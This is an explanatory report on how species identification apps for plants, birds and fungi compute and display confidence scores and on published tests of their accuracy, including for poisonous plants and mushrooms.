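# How lay users read the confidence of species identification apps

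## How does an app get from a photograph to a name, and what does it show the user?

Species identification apps name a plant, animal or fungus from a photograph, or a bird from a recording of its song. Research institutes and charities offer some for free, including Pl@ntNet in France, Flora Incognita in Germany, iNaturalist and its simpler sister app Seek in California, and Merlin, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's bird app, in New York State. Companies sell others by subscription, such as PictureThis for plants and Picture Mushroom for fungi. INRAE (2026), a French agricultural research institute, counts nearly 25 million Pl@ntNet users over ten years, and iNaturalist's *New setting available for simplified observation flow* reports that up to 1.8 million people use Seek each month.

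Most lay users open the app because they do not know the species, so they cannot check the name against their own knowledge. They have to judge the name by whatever the app shows beside it, which may be a percentage, a phrase such as "pretty sure", a list of candidates or nothing at all.

Accuracy is the share of an app's answers that are correct. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its results; in a well-calibrated app, answers scored 90% are right nine times in ten. Reliance is acting on the app's answer. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. The twenty Merlin users interviewed for the paper trusted the app but still checked its suggestions before accepting them. A confidence display is the obvious tool for bringing reliance into line with accuracy, and judging one requires knowing where the number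 comes from.

### From pixels to raw scores

Suppose a walker photographs a greenish mushroom under an oak in September. The photo is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. Apps usually shrink the photo before identifying the species. Pl@ntNet's *Single-species identification*, a guide for outside programmers, gives a target of 1,280 pixels along the shorter side, which still leaves about 6.5 million numbers for an ordinary phone photo.

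Those numbers go into the classifier, the trained program that scores how well the photograph fits each species on its list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose multipliers are set in training. The program works through photographs already labelled with a species name, and after each batch it shifts the multipliers slightly so that the correct names would score higher next time. Developers don't write in rules about features such as gills or rings. Flora Incognita's image network had 88.9 million adjustable values in 2021, and a full training run on more than a million plant pictures took several months (Mäder, Boho and colleagues, 2021, *The Flora Incognita app*).

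The classifier therefore learns the habits of the photographers along with the look of the species. iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly?* warns users that the model is trained to recognize typical iNaturalist photos of a species, usually phone pictures of living things where they were found, so it tends to do poorly on pinned insects in a museum drawer. A related problem is that a photo of a death cap taken from above doesn't show the sac at the base of the stem, which a mycologist would dig for.

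The list of species an app can name is fixed until the next training run, and a species needs enough photographs to be included. iNaturalist (2026) released a model in January with 112,613 taxa (mostly species, with some genera and families), and adds a taxon once it has around 100 photos from 60 observations. Fungi fare worse than plants or birds under any such rule. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fungi Recognition*, built a mushroom classifier for the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a volunteer recording scheme. The atlas holds records of about 8,300 species, but the training collection covers only the 1,604 that had more than 30 pictures each. The classifier cannot name the rest, which are unlisted species.

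The species lists of commercial apps vary widely in length. Three of the popular mushroom apps that Picek and colleagues looked up in 2021 covered 210, 530 and 900 species. Picture Mushroom now advertises more than 150,000, which is longer than iNaturalist's list for plants, animals and fungi combined. That is about as many fungi as mycologists have described, and most of them have rarely been photographed, so the figure probably counts encyclopedia entries as well as names the classifier can return.

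### From raw scores to shares

The classifier ends with one raw score for every species on its list. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example cuts the walker's list to three species. The death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) causes most fatal mushroom poisonings. The greencracked brittlegill (*Russula virescens*) is a good edible that resembles the death cap because of its similar green cap. The false death cap (*Amanita citrina*) is a paler and much less dangerous relative of the death cap. In this example, their raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, in that order.

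Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative, and mean little by themselves. A function called softmax converts them into shares of one:

share of species k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the raw score of species k, K is the number of species on the list, and exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z. For the walker's photograph, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives confidence scores of 0.67 for the death cap, 0.24 for the brittlegill and 0.09 for the false death cap. An app that shows a percentage usually shows a score of this kind, sometimes after the adjustments for place and season described below. Pl@ntNet's guide gives a real example, a photograph that scored 0.907 for blue bugle (*Ajuga genevensis*) and 0.059 for its relative eastern bugle.

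Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If all three scores were ten lower, at −8, −9 and −10, the shares would be the same, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. So a photograph that fits nothing on the list can in principle produce the same 67% as one that fits the death cap fairly well. The three shares add up to one even if the walker's mushroom belongs to an unlisted species. A participant in *Iphone app AI percentages*, a discussion on iNaturalist's user forum, argued against reading the app's figures as probabilities because there are nearly always species missing from the model.

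Widening the gaps between the raw scores changes the shares but not the order. With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the death cap stays first and its share rises from 67% to 87%. How far a classifier widens the gaps is a by-product of training, and only testing can show whether the resulting percentages match the rate of correct answers.

A genus's score is the sum of its species' scores. The two *Amanita* species in the example score 0.67 and 0.09, so the genus scores 0.76, more than either species. This explains why the user who started the forum discussion saw a red trillium at 29.9% but its genus, *Trillium*, at 84.2%, a difference that had puzzled them. Another participant added up the listed trillium species, got 84.0%, and attributed the remaining 0.2 points to species too unlikely to appear. The first user had also suspected that the percentages were random and, on learning that a Venus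 flytrap had scored 99.8%, asked why it was not 100%. It was not 100% because the formula gives every other species on the list some share, however tiny.

The usual measures of a classifier's accuracy come from ranking the shares. Top-one accuracy is how often the correct species is the first name given, and top-five accuracy is how often it is among the first five. The difference between them is how often the correct name is in second to fifth place, where a user won't see it if the app shows only one name. *Identification Tool Suggestions*, a message from the early days of iNaturalist's classifier, reports that the right name came first 57% of the time and was in the first two 66% of the time.

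*Image recognition in iRecord*, from the UK's Biological Records Centre, gives a classifier's accuracy on moths as 92% when every picture counts equally and 80% when every species counts equally. The second figure is lower because the classifier does worse on rarely photographed species. Someone who mostly sees common moths will get accuracy close to the first figure, but the second is more relevant to someone who has found an unusual one.

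### Place, season and habitat

Most of the larger apps also use the date and location from the walker's phone. If a species is common in these woods in September, a photograph that could show either that species or a rare one probably shows the common one. A species' base rate is how common it is among the things people photograph, and the base rates in a set of training pictures seldom match those in a particular wood.

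Picek and colleagues set out the correction. Multiply each share by the species' base rate where the photograph was taken, divide by its base rate in the training pictures, and rescale so that the shares add up to one again:

new share of k ∝ old share of k × (base rate of k here / base rate of k in training)

Suppose half the training pictures in the three-species example showed death caps, because people like to photograph them, and a quarter showed each of the other two species. In the walker's wood, 60% of such finds are brittlegills, 20% are death caps and 20% are false death caps. Dividing each species' share in the wood by its share of the training pictures gives multipliers of 0.4 for the death cap, 2.4 for the brittlegill and 0.8 for the false death cap. After rescaling, the brittlegill is at 63%, the death cap at 29% and the false death cap at 8%.

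The base-rate correction has changed the first name for the same photograph from a deadly species to an edible brittlegill. If the base rates are right, the brittlegill is the better guess. But a correction that makes the first name right more often can also move a dangerous species into second place, where an app that displays only one name will not show it.

Picek and colleagues raised top-one accuracy from 48.8% to 52.6% on a test set where every species was equally common, just by correcting for the uneven mix of species in the training pictures. In their newer system, adding facts such as the habitat and what the mushroom was growing on raised accuracy by almost three percentage points and removed about 15% of the errors.

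Apps combine the photograph with location and other data in different ways. Flora Incognita trains one network on pictures, a second on location, date, soil and land cover, and a third that merges their outputs. On iNaturalist, according to its forum, the percentage is a visual match score weighted by a score from a separate location model and then rescaled so that the results sum to one. iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains that by default the list shows only visual matches that the location model expects in the area. If there are none, the app drops this restriction. Merlin also uses place and season to narrow the candidates. eBird, the Cornell bird-recording site that hosts Merlin's help pages, tells users they can switch this off by tapping "I Don't Know" when the app asks where and when they took the picture. This can help with an escaped cage bird, because filters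 built on past records work against finds that are unusual for the area. A mushroom that arrived on the roots of an imported tree poses the same problem.

### The rule that decides what appears

The program now has a long ranked list of species, most with negligible scores, and a rule determines what the user sees. The rule often starts with whether to answer at all. Pl@ntNet rejects pictures it classes as a landscape, a person or an object, and returns an error instead of a species. Outside programmers can override this and request plant names anyway, and can also choose how many names to receive. Pl@ntNet's *FAQ* tells users that an identification can fail because the database has few or no pictures of the species or because the photograph is unsuitable.

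Some apps request more evidence before giving a final identification. Flora Incognita first prompts the user for the type of plant (herb, grass, fern or tree) and then for particular views, such as the flower or the leaf. It stops when one species has a high enough score or when further pictures have stopped adding information. Pl@ntNet accepts up to five pictures of the same plant. Its guide ranks the parts by how useful they are for identification, with flowers first, then fruit, leaf, whole plant and bark, and recommends several pictures of the most useful part rather than one of each.

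When Seek is unsure of a species, it names a broader group instead. In Bay Nature's *An update to the app to identify almost anything almost anywhere* (2019), the reporter points the camera at a clover from waist height and gets "group: dicot", which includes most flowering plants. As the camera moves closer, a row of dots fills in towards the species level, where the camera button turns green. At the time, Seek's list contained 15,798 species and 12,524 broader groups, according to iNaturalist. Users complained that the slightest movement could change the result from a species back to a genus. One of the developers explained that the app classified roughly one video frame a second, treating each as a separate photograph. Any confidence score likewise applies to a particular picture, not to the organism in it.

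### Bird song works differently

Several birds can sing at once, and a set of shares that must add up to one copes badly with that. Sound classifiers therefore usually score each species separately. The software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, an image showing which pitches sound at which moments, and a network much like the ones for photographs processes it in short pieces. BirdNET, a classifier from Cornell and the Chemnitz University of Technology, uses pieces of three seconds. Each raw score then goes through its own formula, with no reference to the others:

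score of species k = 1 / [1 + exp(−z_k)]

If a song classifier gives raw scores of 2 for a robin, 1.5 for a blackbird and −3 for a wren, the sigmoid formula converts them to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.05. The total can exceed one because more than one species may be present. Softmax would give the robin 0.62 and the blackbird 0.38, because it treats the species as alternatives and makes their scores add up to one. A score of 0.82 from a song classifier therefore means something different from 0.82 from a photo classifier, even if two apps display them in the same way. Neither formula guarantees that the score equals the chance of being right.

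### What the user sees

The table groups the main tools by what they show on screen as of 2026. The entries for ObsIdentify, BirdNET, PictureThis and Google Lens describe versions in use in 2025, and any update can change these details.

| Tool | Main form of display | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, new iPhone app | Percentage | A top match and alternatives, each with a figure to one decimal place |
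| Pl@ntNet | Score | A ranked list of species, each with its confidence level |
| ObsIdentify (Dutch and Belgian wildlife) | Percentage | A species name with a figure |
| iNaturalist, older interface | Phrase | "Pretty sure" of a genus or other group, then species without figures |
| BirdNET phone app | Phrase | A species with words such as "almost certain" |
| Flora Incognita | Ranked list or single name | One species, or a short list of similar ones in order of probability |
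| Merlin, photo and sound | List | The birds that best match the picture or recording |
| Picture Mushroom | List | Several similar species, with pictures for the user to compare |
| PictureThis | Single name | One headline species with a care and information page |
| Seek | Single name | The narrowest group or species the app will commit to |
| Google Lens | Pictures and prose | Similar images with links, often under a written summary |
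| ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Prose | A paragraph naming one or more species |

iNaturalist's case is the most instructive, because its makers have come down on both sides. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a 2019 forum discussion, a member of the team said that the classifier's scores ran from 0 to 1 but were meant mainly for putting suggestions in order. The team kept them off every screen because people would be tempted to treat them as confidence, and to lean on "the cryptic opinion of this black box" over their own judgement. The newer iPhone app displays them. When iNaturalist announced its simplified screen, built around a single top match, one tester wrote "I especially like the confidence in percent" and begged for it everywhere.

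Some users badly want the figures. In mid-2026 an Android user, Bora, asked in *Feature parity request* for the same figures on Android, where the current app lacked them, and added that the difference had become a factor in choosing a new phone. Somebody else asked under that request whether nine out of ten suggestions scored at 90% should turn out right, which is the correct question to ask of any such display.

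Merlin shows no number, but its words can still mislead. Its help pages have an entry on why the app calls some birds "Likely" or "Unlikely" near the user today. These labels describe how often a species turns up at that place and date (its base rate), not how well the photograph matches, though a beginner could easily take "Likely" to mean "this is likely your bird". Cornell's help text, as quoted in Daily Kos' *Dawn Chorus Merlin a magical tool for birdwatchers*, says that Merlin is not always right and "relies on you to confirm" the match. eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* explains that when birdwatchers upload pictures to eBird, the same classifier shows only the species with the highest confidence, even if it has detected several in the frame.

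General chatbots work differently from the systems described above. A chatbot generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time, applying softmax to possible next fragments of text rather than to a fixed list of species. Its choice between "This appears to be a brittlegill" and "this is definitely a brittlegill" is therefore not tied to a table of species scores, and if the user asks for a percentage, it generates that the same way. The names can still be good, but the certainty a chatbot expresses is different in kind from a classifier's, and nobody can work it out from a formula.

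An app's brand also doesn't reliably show which program identifies the species. Pl@ntNet and Flora Incognita both let outside developers send pictures to their classifiers. Birder AI says in *Best Bird Identification Apps in 2026, Compared* that its paid bird app uses GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, for photographs and BirdNET for sound, so subscribers get two quite different kinds of confidence from the same app.

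### "Edible or toxic?"

Many users who photograph a mushroom want to know whether it is safe to eat. An ordinary classifier can't measure poison from a photograph. The app finds a name, then looks up what its database holds under that name, so the edibility label is only as reliable as the identification. In the walker's reweighted example, the brittlegill ranks first, and its entry would read "edible" without mentioning the 29% assigned to the death cap. Unless the app carries the doubt over from the list of names to the safety label, the user sees a definite answer based on an uncertain identification.

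The store page for *Mushroom Identifier & Forage*, an iPhone app subtitled "Scan Fungi, Edible or Toxic?", tells buyers that their life could be at risk and offers to "Instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI". It calls the app an expert mycologist and a safety companion. It ends by saying that results "should not be treated as medical or dietary advice" and that users should consult local experts when unsure. This disclaimer seems to contradict the offer, since telling someone whether a mushroom is safe to eat is dietary advice. The app has only five ratings on the page, so it is better evidence of what a developer can publish than of what most developers do.

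Picture Mushroom had passed a million Android downloads by 2021. Its store page advertises warnings about only "some toxic mushrooms", so that users can stay away from them, and lists "toxicity ID" as a feature for paying subscribers. One reviewer quotes a stronger disclaimer inside the app, that "content feedback CAN NOT be used as any basis for EATING or TOUCHING". NATURE MOBILE, the publisher of Mushrooms PRO, promises "suggested species matches" from a photo. It puts edibility, toxicity and look-alikes in the species profiles, where it expects users to compare characteristics. Users can also filter species by edibility.

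The non-profit makers mostly don't mention eating what users identify. iNaturalist's store descriptions for Seek and for its main app both leave it out, and the main app's description stresses that real people review what users submit. But non-profit makers also use bold language. Flora Incognita, which added about 3,000 lichens and fungi in 2025, tells users of any age and level of knowledge that they can expect "easy and safe plant identification". Mäder and colleagues wrote in 2021 that users could now "reliably identify plants regardless of their botanical knowledge level".

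One Picture Mushroom reviewer describes scanning a mushroom within reach of the family dog and moving the dog because the app identified the mushroom as very poisonous. The same reviewer complains that every mushroom they look up comes with an instruction not to touch or eat it, and wonders whether the app is cursed. The reviewer who quoted the disclaimer uses the app to confirm a suspicion, checks the result against other sources and with more experienced people, and then eats the mushrooms.

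## How often are plant and bird apps right?

The best plant apps name the right species for roughly 75% to 90% of photographs of wild plants in Europe and North America, at least when people with some training take the pictures. They get the genus right more often. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 earlier studies of plant apps and found a wider range of accuracies, from 44% to 98.8%, with an average of 73.5%. The results vary because the apps differ, and because testers photographed different things and marked the answers differently.

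### The Alberta test

Wanigasinghe and colleagues ran the newest published test. In 2023, two botanists surveyed 54 plots of grassland and forest in Alberta, Canada, each smaller than a square metre, and marked plants for a second team to photograph with ordinary phones. The photographers therefore couldn't skip scruffy or half-eaten plants, as testers who choose their own tend to do. They took 5,291 photos of 119 species, which the researchers ran through Flora Incognita in March 2024 and iNaturalist that August, so the results are for versions of the apps that are more than two years old.

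The first name Flora Incognita suggested was the right species for 79.2% of the photos and the right genus for 88.4%. For iNaturalist, the figures were 66.5% and 73.7%. The researchers counted only the first name because they assumed field technicians wouldn't know when to prefer a lower one, which is surely true of most lay users too. They also left out 209 photos for which Flora Incognita's best confidence score was below 0.2, because the app gives no name below that score. For comparison, they used an accuracy of 90% to 95% for botanists surveying plots, which they derived from a review of 59 studies of surveyors' errors. The Alberta botanists needed a laboratory to settle the identification of about 11% of their records.

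Most of the apps' shortfall came from grasses and the similar-looking sedges and rushes.

| Type of plant | Flora Incognita, species right | iNaturalist, species right |
|---|---|---|
| Herbs | 87% | 79% |
| Trees | 85% | 79% |
| Shrubs | 84% | 71% |
| Grasses, sedges and rushes | 53% | 32% |

Telling grasses apart often depends on features such as the ligule, a tiny flap where the leaf meets the stem, which phone photos rarely show. The grassland sites also got less than half their usual rain, few grasses flowered, and 74% of the photos in this group showed only leaves and stems. When a photo did include flowers or seeds, accuracy was 32.5 percentage points higher in Flora Incognita and 50.1 points higher in iNaturalist. Flora Incognita correctly identified the sedge *Carex inops* in only 11% of photos, and iNaturalist in only 5%.

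Photo quality mattered mainly for iNaturalist, which did 15% to 23% better with sharp, well-lit photos than with average or poor ones. Flora Incognita did about as well with average photos as with good ones. Other plants in the frame made little difference, except for grasses.

Averaging the scores from different views of the same plant, typically four, also helped, raising accuracy to 72.5% for iNaturalist and 80.9% for Flora Incognita. Flora Incognita already combines views in this way, but iNaturalist analyses each photo separately, so its users don't get this benefit when they upload several. Averaging made results worse for about 20 species in each app.

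Flora Incognita did not list seven of the Alberta plant species. It got the genus right for 61.5% of the photos of these species and wrong for the rest.

### Leaves, flowers and the cautious app

Most walkers see most plants when they are not in flower, and a test in Ireland shows that apps identify plants less accurately then. Campbell, Peacock and Bacon (2023), in *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications ability to identify*, compared six apps on 38 species of herbaceous plant. They photographed flowers and leaves separately on five or ten plants of each species, always with the same Samsung phone, and took 280 pictures of flowers and 280 of leaves.

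One scoring method counted an answer as right only if the first name listed was the correct species. The other gave three points for the right species, two for the right genus or one for the right family, plus up to five more depending on how high the right answer came in the list, for a maximum of eight.

| App | First name right, flowers | First name right, leaves | Average points, flowers | Average points, leaves |
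|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet | 88% | 80% | 7.75 | 7.54 |
| LeafSnap | 84% | 77% | 7.73 | 7.50 |
| Google Lens | 68% | 55% | 7.27 | 6.40 |
| Seek | 52% | 23% | 6.36 | 3.91 |
| PlantSnap | 36% | 17% | 6.41 | 4.49 |
| iNaturalist | 4% | 7% | 6.45 | 5.99 |

Seek and PlantSnap lost more than half their accuracy when identifying plants from a leaf alone, while Pl@ntNet and LeafSnap lost between six and eight percentage points.

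iNaturalist's exact score on flowers was only 3.57% (ten of 280 photos). That score alone is misleading, because iNaturalist often puts a genus at the top of its list when it is unsure of the species, and the first marking scheme counts a correct genus as wrong. The second scheme gives a correct genus in first place seven points out of eight. Under that scheme, iNaturalist's average on flowers was level with Seek's and PlantSnap's, and its average on leaves was well ahead of both.

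The points scheme also favours apps that rarely name a species, because a right family in first place earns six points, the same as a right species in third place. It is harsh on Seek, which gets no points for a true but broad answer such as "dicot" for a buttercup leaf. Seek averaged 3.91 points on leaves and got the species right for 23% of them, so more than 40% of its leaf photos must have scored zero. The averages don't show how many of those answers were wrong and how many were only vague.

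A user who is told only that a plant is "a buttercup" knows there is more to find out, but a user who is given the wrong species of buttercup doesn't. *Assessing the accuracy of free automated plant identification applications* (Hart, Bosley and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring this difference. For the study, 16 people who work in ecology took quick phone pictures of wild plants in the United Kingdom, and the resulting 857 photos of 277 species were run through five apps. Pl@ntNet and LeafSnap each got the species right first time for about 87% of the photos and Seek for 66%, so Seek looks about 20 points worse on this measure.

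But Seek marks some of its names as confirmed and offers the rest only as possibilities. It confirmed a species for 562 photos, all correctly. When its first suggestion missed the species, it still had the right genus 80% of the time. A user who acted only on confirmed names would have made no mistakes but had no species for a third of the plants, while one who always took Pl@ntNet's first name would have been wrong 115 times. Which is better depends on what the person wants the name for. Hart and colleagues' photographers were practised and their plants mostly common, so a beginner shouldn't expect Seek's confirmed names to be right every time.

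In the same test, the right species came first for 69% of photos across all five apps and appeared in the first five suggestions for 85%. At least one of the three best apps listed it first for 96% of photos, but users can only benefit from this if they can tell which of the three is right.

The gap between species and genus accuracy was even wider in New York State, where Scholten (2025), in *Should AI Replace Field Botanists?*, tested four apps on 518 species that professionals had identified. The first suggestion was the right species about 51% of the time, while the two best apps got the genus right for at least 95%. Accuracy fell for genera with many species in the area, since there are more near-identical relatives to choose from. The Alberta team saw the same with sedges and goldenrods. High genus accuracy is therefore a good reason to trust the genus an app suggests, but not much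 reason to trust the species.

### Rare plants, distant places and untrained photographers

Hart and colleagues warn that most tests, including their own, probably overstate accuracy, because testers tend to photograph common species and the apps were trained on many pictures of those. They also expect the apps to do worse in countries where few people upload photographs.

A test in Hawaii partly bears this out. Local specialists put 250 expertly identified photos through five apps in 2023, and report in Plant Pono's *Identify Plants Like a Pro* that every app did worse on rare native plants than on common ones. The apps also did poorly on garden plants, which surprised the testers, who blame a shortage of tropical species in the training pictures. iNaturalist, which finished last on species in Ireland, came first overall and scored 43 out of 50 on common natives. Part marks for a correct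 genus or a correct name lower in the list will have helped it, and the large number of people in Hawaii who use iNaturalist may have too.

The testers in all of these studies knew plants well and knew what a useful photograph looks like. The photographs closest to an ordinary user's come from a weed science class, whose instructor describes its autumn 2025 test in Michigan State University Extension's *Plant identification?*. Each group of students photographed ten plants around the campus without any advice on how to take the pictures. The list deliberately included seedlings and grasses that weren't flowering. The students tried three apps and three chatbots, each between 136 and 203 times.

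PictureThis was the most accurate, naming the right species in 76% of its answers, or 88% counting those that were partly right. ChatGPT was second at 54%. Google Lens, Gemini, Copilot and Seek followed in that order, with scores from 48% down to 28%. Even PictureThis got only 36% of grass seedlings and 57% of grasses that weren't flowering. The class also found that the chatbots could read file names and plant labels in the background, so it removed these clues to make the test fair. Chatbot makers replace their models every few months, so the chatbot figures apply only to the versions available that autumn.

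Results for the ordinary apps also depend on when they were tested. In *Application and pitfalls of the use of plant ID apps*, Jones and Jones (2025) reran photos from a 2020 test through the same apps in 2023. All the apps had improved, by around 20 percentage points. On plants from a two-day survey of urban wild flora in eastern Scotland, the best apps, which included Flora Incognita and Pl@ntNet, identified 80% to 90% to the correct species. Hart and colleagues chose their apps in 2020 and Campbell and colleagues theirs in 2021, so both tests probably understate the same apps' current accuracy.

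### The 98.8% figure

The highest published accuracy figure comes from a retest of Hart and colleagues' photographs. In *More than rapid identification*, Rzanny, Bebber and colleagues (2024) ran them through Flora Incognita, which the original test hadn't included. At first, the app agreed with the published labels more than 90% of the time. The team then reviewed the disagreements with outside botanists and found that some labels were wrong, some plants had two accepted names, some photos contained several species, and some young plants were ones nobody could identify from the picture. After accounting for these problems, the team put the app's accuracy at 98.8%.

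According to Botany One's *Plant ID Apps Can Match Expert Botanists at Species Recognition*, botanists judged a plant ID app definitely right on 819 of 842 photos, or 97%, and definitely wrong on eight. They couldn't settle the other 15.

The recheck of Flora Incognita's results is good evidence that tests can count testers' mistakes against an app, but weaker evidence that the app is as good as an expert. *Study on identification accuracy* states that the researchers make the app themselves. They rechecked only the photos where the app and the label disagreed, so any photo where both were wrong in the same way still counts as a success. Hart and colleagues' results for five apps were not rechecked in this way, so Pl@ntNet's 87% should be compared with Flora Incognita's first-pass figure, not its 98.8%.

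The same app scored 79% in Alberta. Only about 7% of the British photos showed grasses, sedges or rushes, and the British photographers could choose their plants. A user photographing a flower in a European meadow in June can reasonably expect results near the top of the range, but a user in a dry Canadian grassland can't.

### Poisonous plants

For *Swipe Right*, Otter, Mayer and Tomaszewski (2021) photographed 17 toxic plant species, mostly in parks and gardens in southern California. They photographed at least ten plants of each species, with separate pictures of leaves, flowers and the whole plant where possible. PictureThis identified 96% of the photos correctly, Pl@ntNet 91% and PlantSnap 56%. The study's most quoted result is lower and easy to misread, because it counts a species as correctly identified only if the app got none of its photos wrong. By that measure, PictureThis identified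 10 of the 17 species, Pl@ntNet eight and PlantSnap one. Campbell and colleagues repeat the Pl@ntNet figure as though the app had recognized only 47% of the plants.

Averages like these don't show how well the apps identify the species that matter most. Poison hemlock (*Conium maculatum*) can kill, and it resembles wild carrot. PictureThis recognized it in all 30 photos, Pl@ntNet in 18 of 20 and PlantSnap in 7 of 30. Because the sample is so small, even 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, according to the study's calculation. Pl@ntNet's two misses are more worrying, given that the app did well overall. The study concluded that the apps weren't ready for use on their own in a poisoning.

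The Queensland Poisons Information Centre in Australia later tested apps on real cases of suspected plant poisoning. Between February 2022 and January 2023, a botanist identified the plants in 25 cases from pictures, and six researchers ran the same pictures through six apps. McNeill, Knoeckel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of plant identification applications to identify plants in suspected poisoning cases*, report that PictureThis agreed with the botanist 74% of the time, Pl@ntNet and Plant Identifier 72% each, and PlantSnap 38%. Researchers using the same app on the same case sometimes got different answers.

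Three of these apps were also in the Californian test, and each scored about 20 points lower in Queensland. The plants themselves may explain part of the gap, and the sample of 25 cases is small, with a margin of error of more than 15 points either way. But a gap is to be expected when photos come from real incidents and nobody has selected the species in advance, as when a parent photographs a chewed leaf.

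McNeill and colleagues concluded that the apps weren't reliable enough for poison centres to base advice on. The American service, Poison Control, is similarly cautious. Its *Plant Identification Help* recommends PictureThis because it scored better than most, but says staff are "hesitant to rely on a plant-identification app alone for a possible poisoning".

### Bird sound: missed birds and phantom birds

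A bird sound app produces a running list rather than a single name, so it can both miss a bird that sang and report one that wasn't there. Researchers measure missed birds with recall, the share of the birds or calls present that the app picks up. They measure false reports with precision, the share of the app's reports that are correct. An app can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Merlin's main weakness is that it misses birds. In 2023, Brooke Goodman and colleagues ran 144 counts in a Maine forest, with a human surveyor working alongside Merlin. *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports 382 detections by the humans and 222 by Merlin. Precision was much closer, at 92% for the humans and 86% for Merlin. In all, Merlin reported 12 species that weren't there. It correctly found four species that the surveyors missed, and they found eight that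 Merlin missed. The comparison slightly favours the humans because they could also use their eyes. Goodman mentions a silent barred owl that sat in full view.

When two phones ran Merlin at the same time in the same place, they produced different lists in 57% of the counts. Goodman suggests that microphone quality or the phone's position explains the difference. For a beginner, this is probably the study's most useful result and the easiest to check, since two friends can repeat the test on a morning walk.

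*Mocking Bird (Mimus polyglottos) calls potentially confound acoustic indices of bird diversity* (2024) checked Merlin's output at ten sites and found an average accuracy of about 81%. It traced about 31% of the false detections to mockingbirds, which imitate other species. Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces, and Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* attributes many of its errors to short audio.

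Researchers have tested BirdNET on a far larger scale, mostly on recordings from unattended microphones. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (2026) covers 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites on every continent, all annotated by local experts. Between 57% and 71% of BirdNET's identifications were correct, depending on the continent. The share of calls it detected was generally lower and varied more from place to place.

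BirdNET reports many more birds that aren't there when the user sets a low minimum confidence score. In *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* (2024), the program at its default settings listed 51 species from a set of Nebraska recordings in which people found 31. Reliability also varied widely by species. With a minimum score of 0.1, all sampled detections of the common nighthawk were correct, compared with only 12% of those of the tree swallow.

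*BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (2025), a study in a European city, shows the trade-off between false reports and missed species. With its default settings, BirdNET reported 93 species where experts had found 23. With stricter settings it reported 20, of which 19 were present, including a song thrush that the experts had overlooked. However, it missed five species that the experts had found. Lowering the minimum score to 0.54 recovered three of those five but added nine false species.

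The researchers could find good settings because they had the experts' list to compare against, which a person in a park doesn't have. But someone who walks towards a singing bird probably gets a cleaner recording than a recorder strapped to a tree. The tests also predate BirdNET Live, a new phone app from BirdNET's makers, which the University of Würzburg's *Identify birds offline* (2026) announced in July.

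Mistaken detections become a problem for other people once users report them as sightings. According to Audubon, eBird's volunteer reviewers face a growing number of doubtful reports based on Merlin. Merlin also helps the database by picking up high-pitched songs that birdwatchers with hearing loss miss, and it may be correcting a long-standing undercount of the Philadelphia vireo, a small songbird that is easy to overlook.

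eBird asks users not to report a bird on Merlin's suggestion unless they have considered the identification independently and are confident of it. They should also set the location before settling on a name, and attach the recording to their list. The guidance for Wisconsin, eBird's *Merlin Sound ID*, is blunter. It tells birdwatchers to leave out any species that only Merlin detected, and doesn't accept "Merlin IDed it" as evidence for a rare one.

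## How often are mushroom apps and chatbots right, and which mistakes are dangerous?

A recent study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 mushroom identification tools on more than 100 photographs of close to 60 species. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to an Australian newspaper's account, *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The best tool was therefore about as accurate as a good plant app, but with about 100 photographs, the margin of error on its result is around seven percentage points either way.

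One mushroom was identified as an apple, so at least one of the 12 was probably a more general tool than a classifier trained only on fungi. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, the light was poor, the mushroom was still a button, or someone had already cleaned it for cooking. The last two conditions are especially worrying with death caps, because a white skin hides the green colour of a young one, and someone who checks their mushrooms at home may already have cut off the base of the stem, where the identifying sac is.

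These failure rates count every wrong name equally, whether a tool confuses two edible mushrooms or identifies a death cap as an edible species. Anyone thinking of eating the mushroom needs to know how often the second kind of mistake happens, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

### An older test on poison-centre photographs

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), an earlier Australian study, reports results for poisonous species separately. The Victorian Poisons Information Centre and the Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria received photographs of 78 specimens in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers independently ran the photographs through three apps, and a mycologist confirmed the species.

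| App | All specimens right | Poisonous species right | Death caps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The death cap percentages are consistent with 15 attempts per app, of which 9, 10 and 4 were right. If so, the top two apps differ by a single attempt. The researchers also report that Picture Mushroom falsely identified the death cap twice and iNaturalist once. This presumably means that the apps mistook other mushrooms for death caps, since both failed to recognize actual death caps more often than that.

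The study's confidence intervals are very wide. The interval for Picture Mushroom's overall score runs from 0% to 100%, probably because the three researchers got quite different results from the same app. The ranking of the apps therefore means little. All three versions are also now about five years old. The researchers concluded that the apps, used alone, weren't reliable enough to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

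Users seemed happy with these apps in October 2021, when Picek and colleagues recorded average review scores of 4.3 out of 5 for Mushroom Identificator and 4.2 for Picture Mushroom. Most reviewers probably never learn which species they photographed, so a wrong answer doesn't lower the app's rating.

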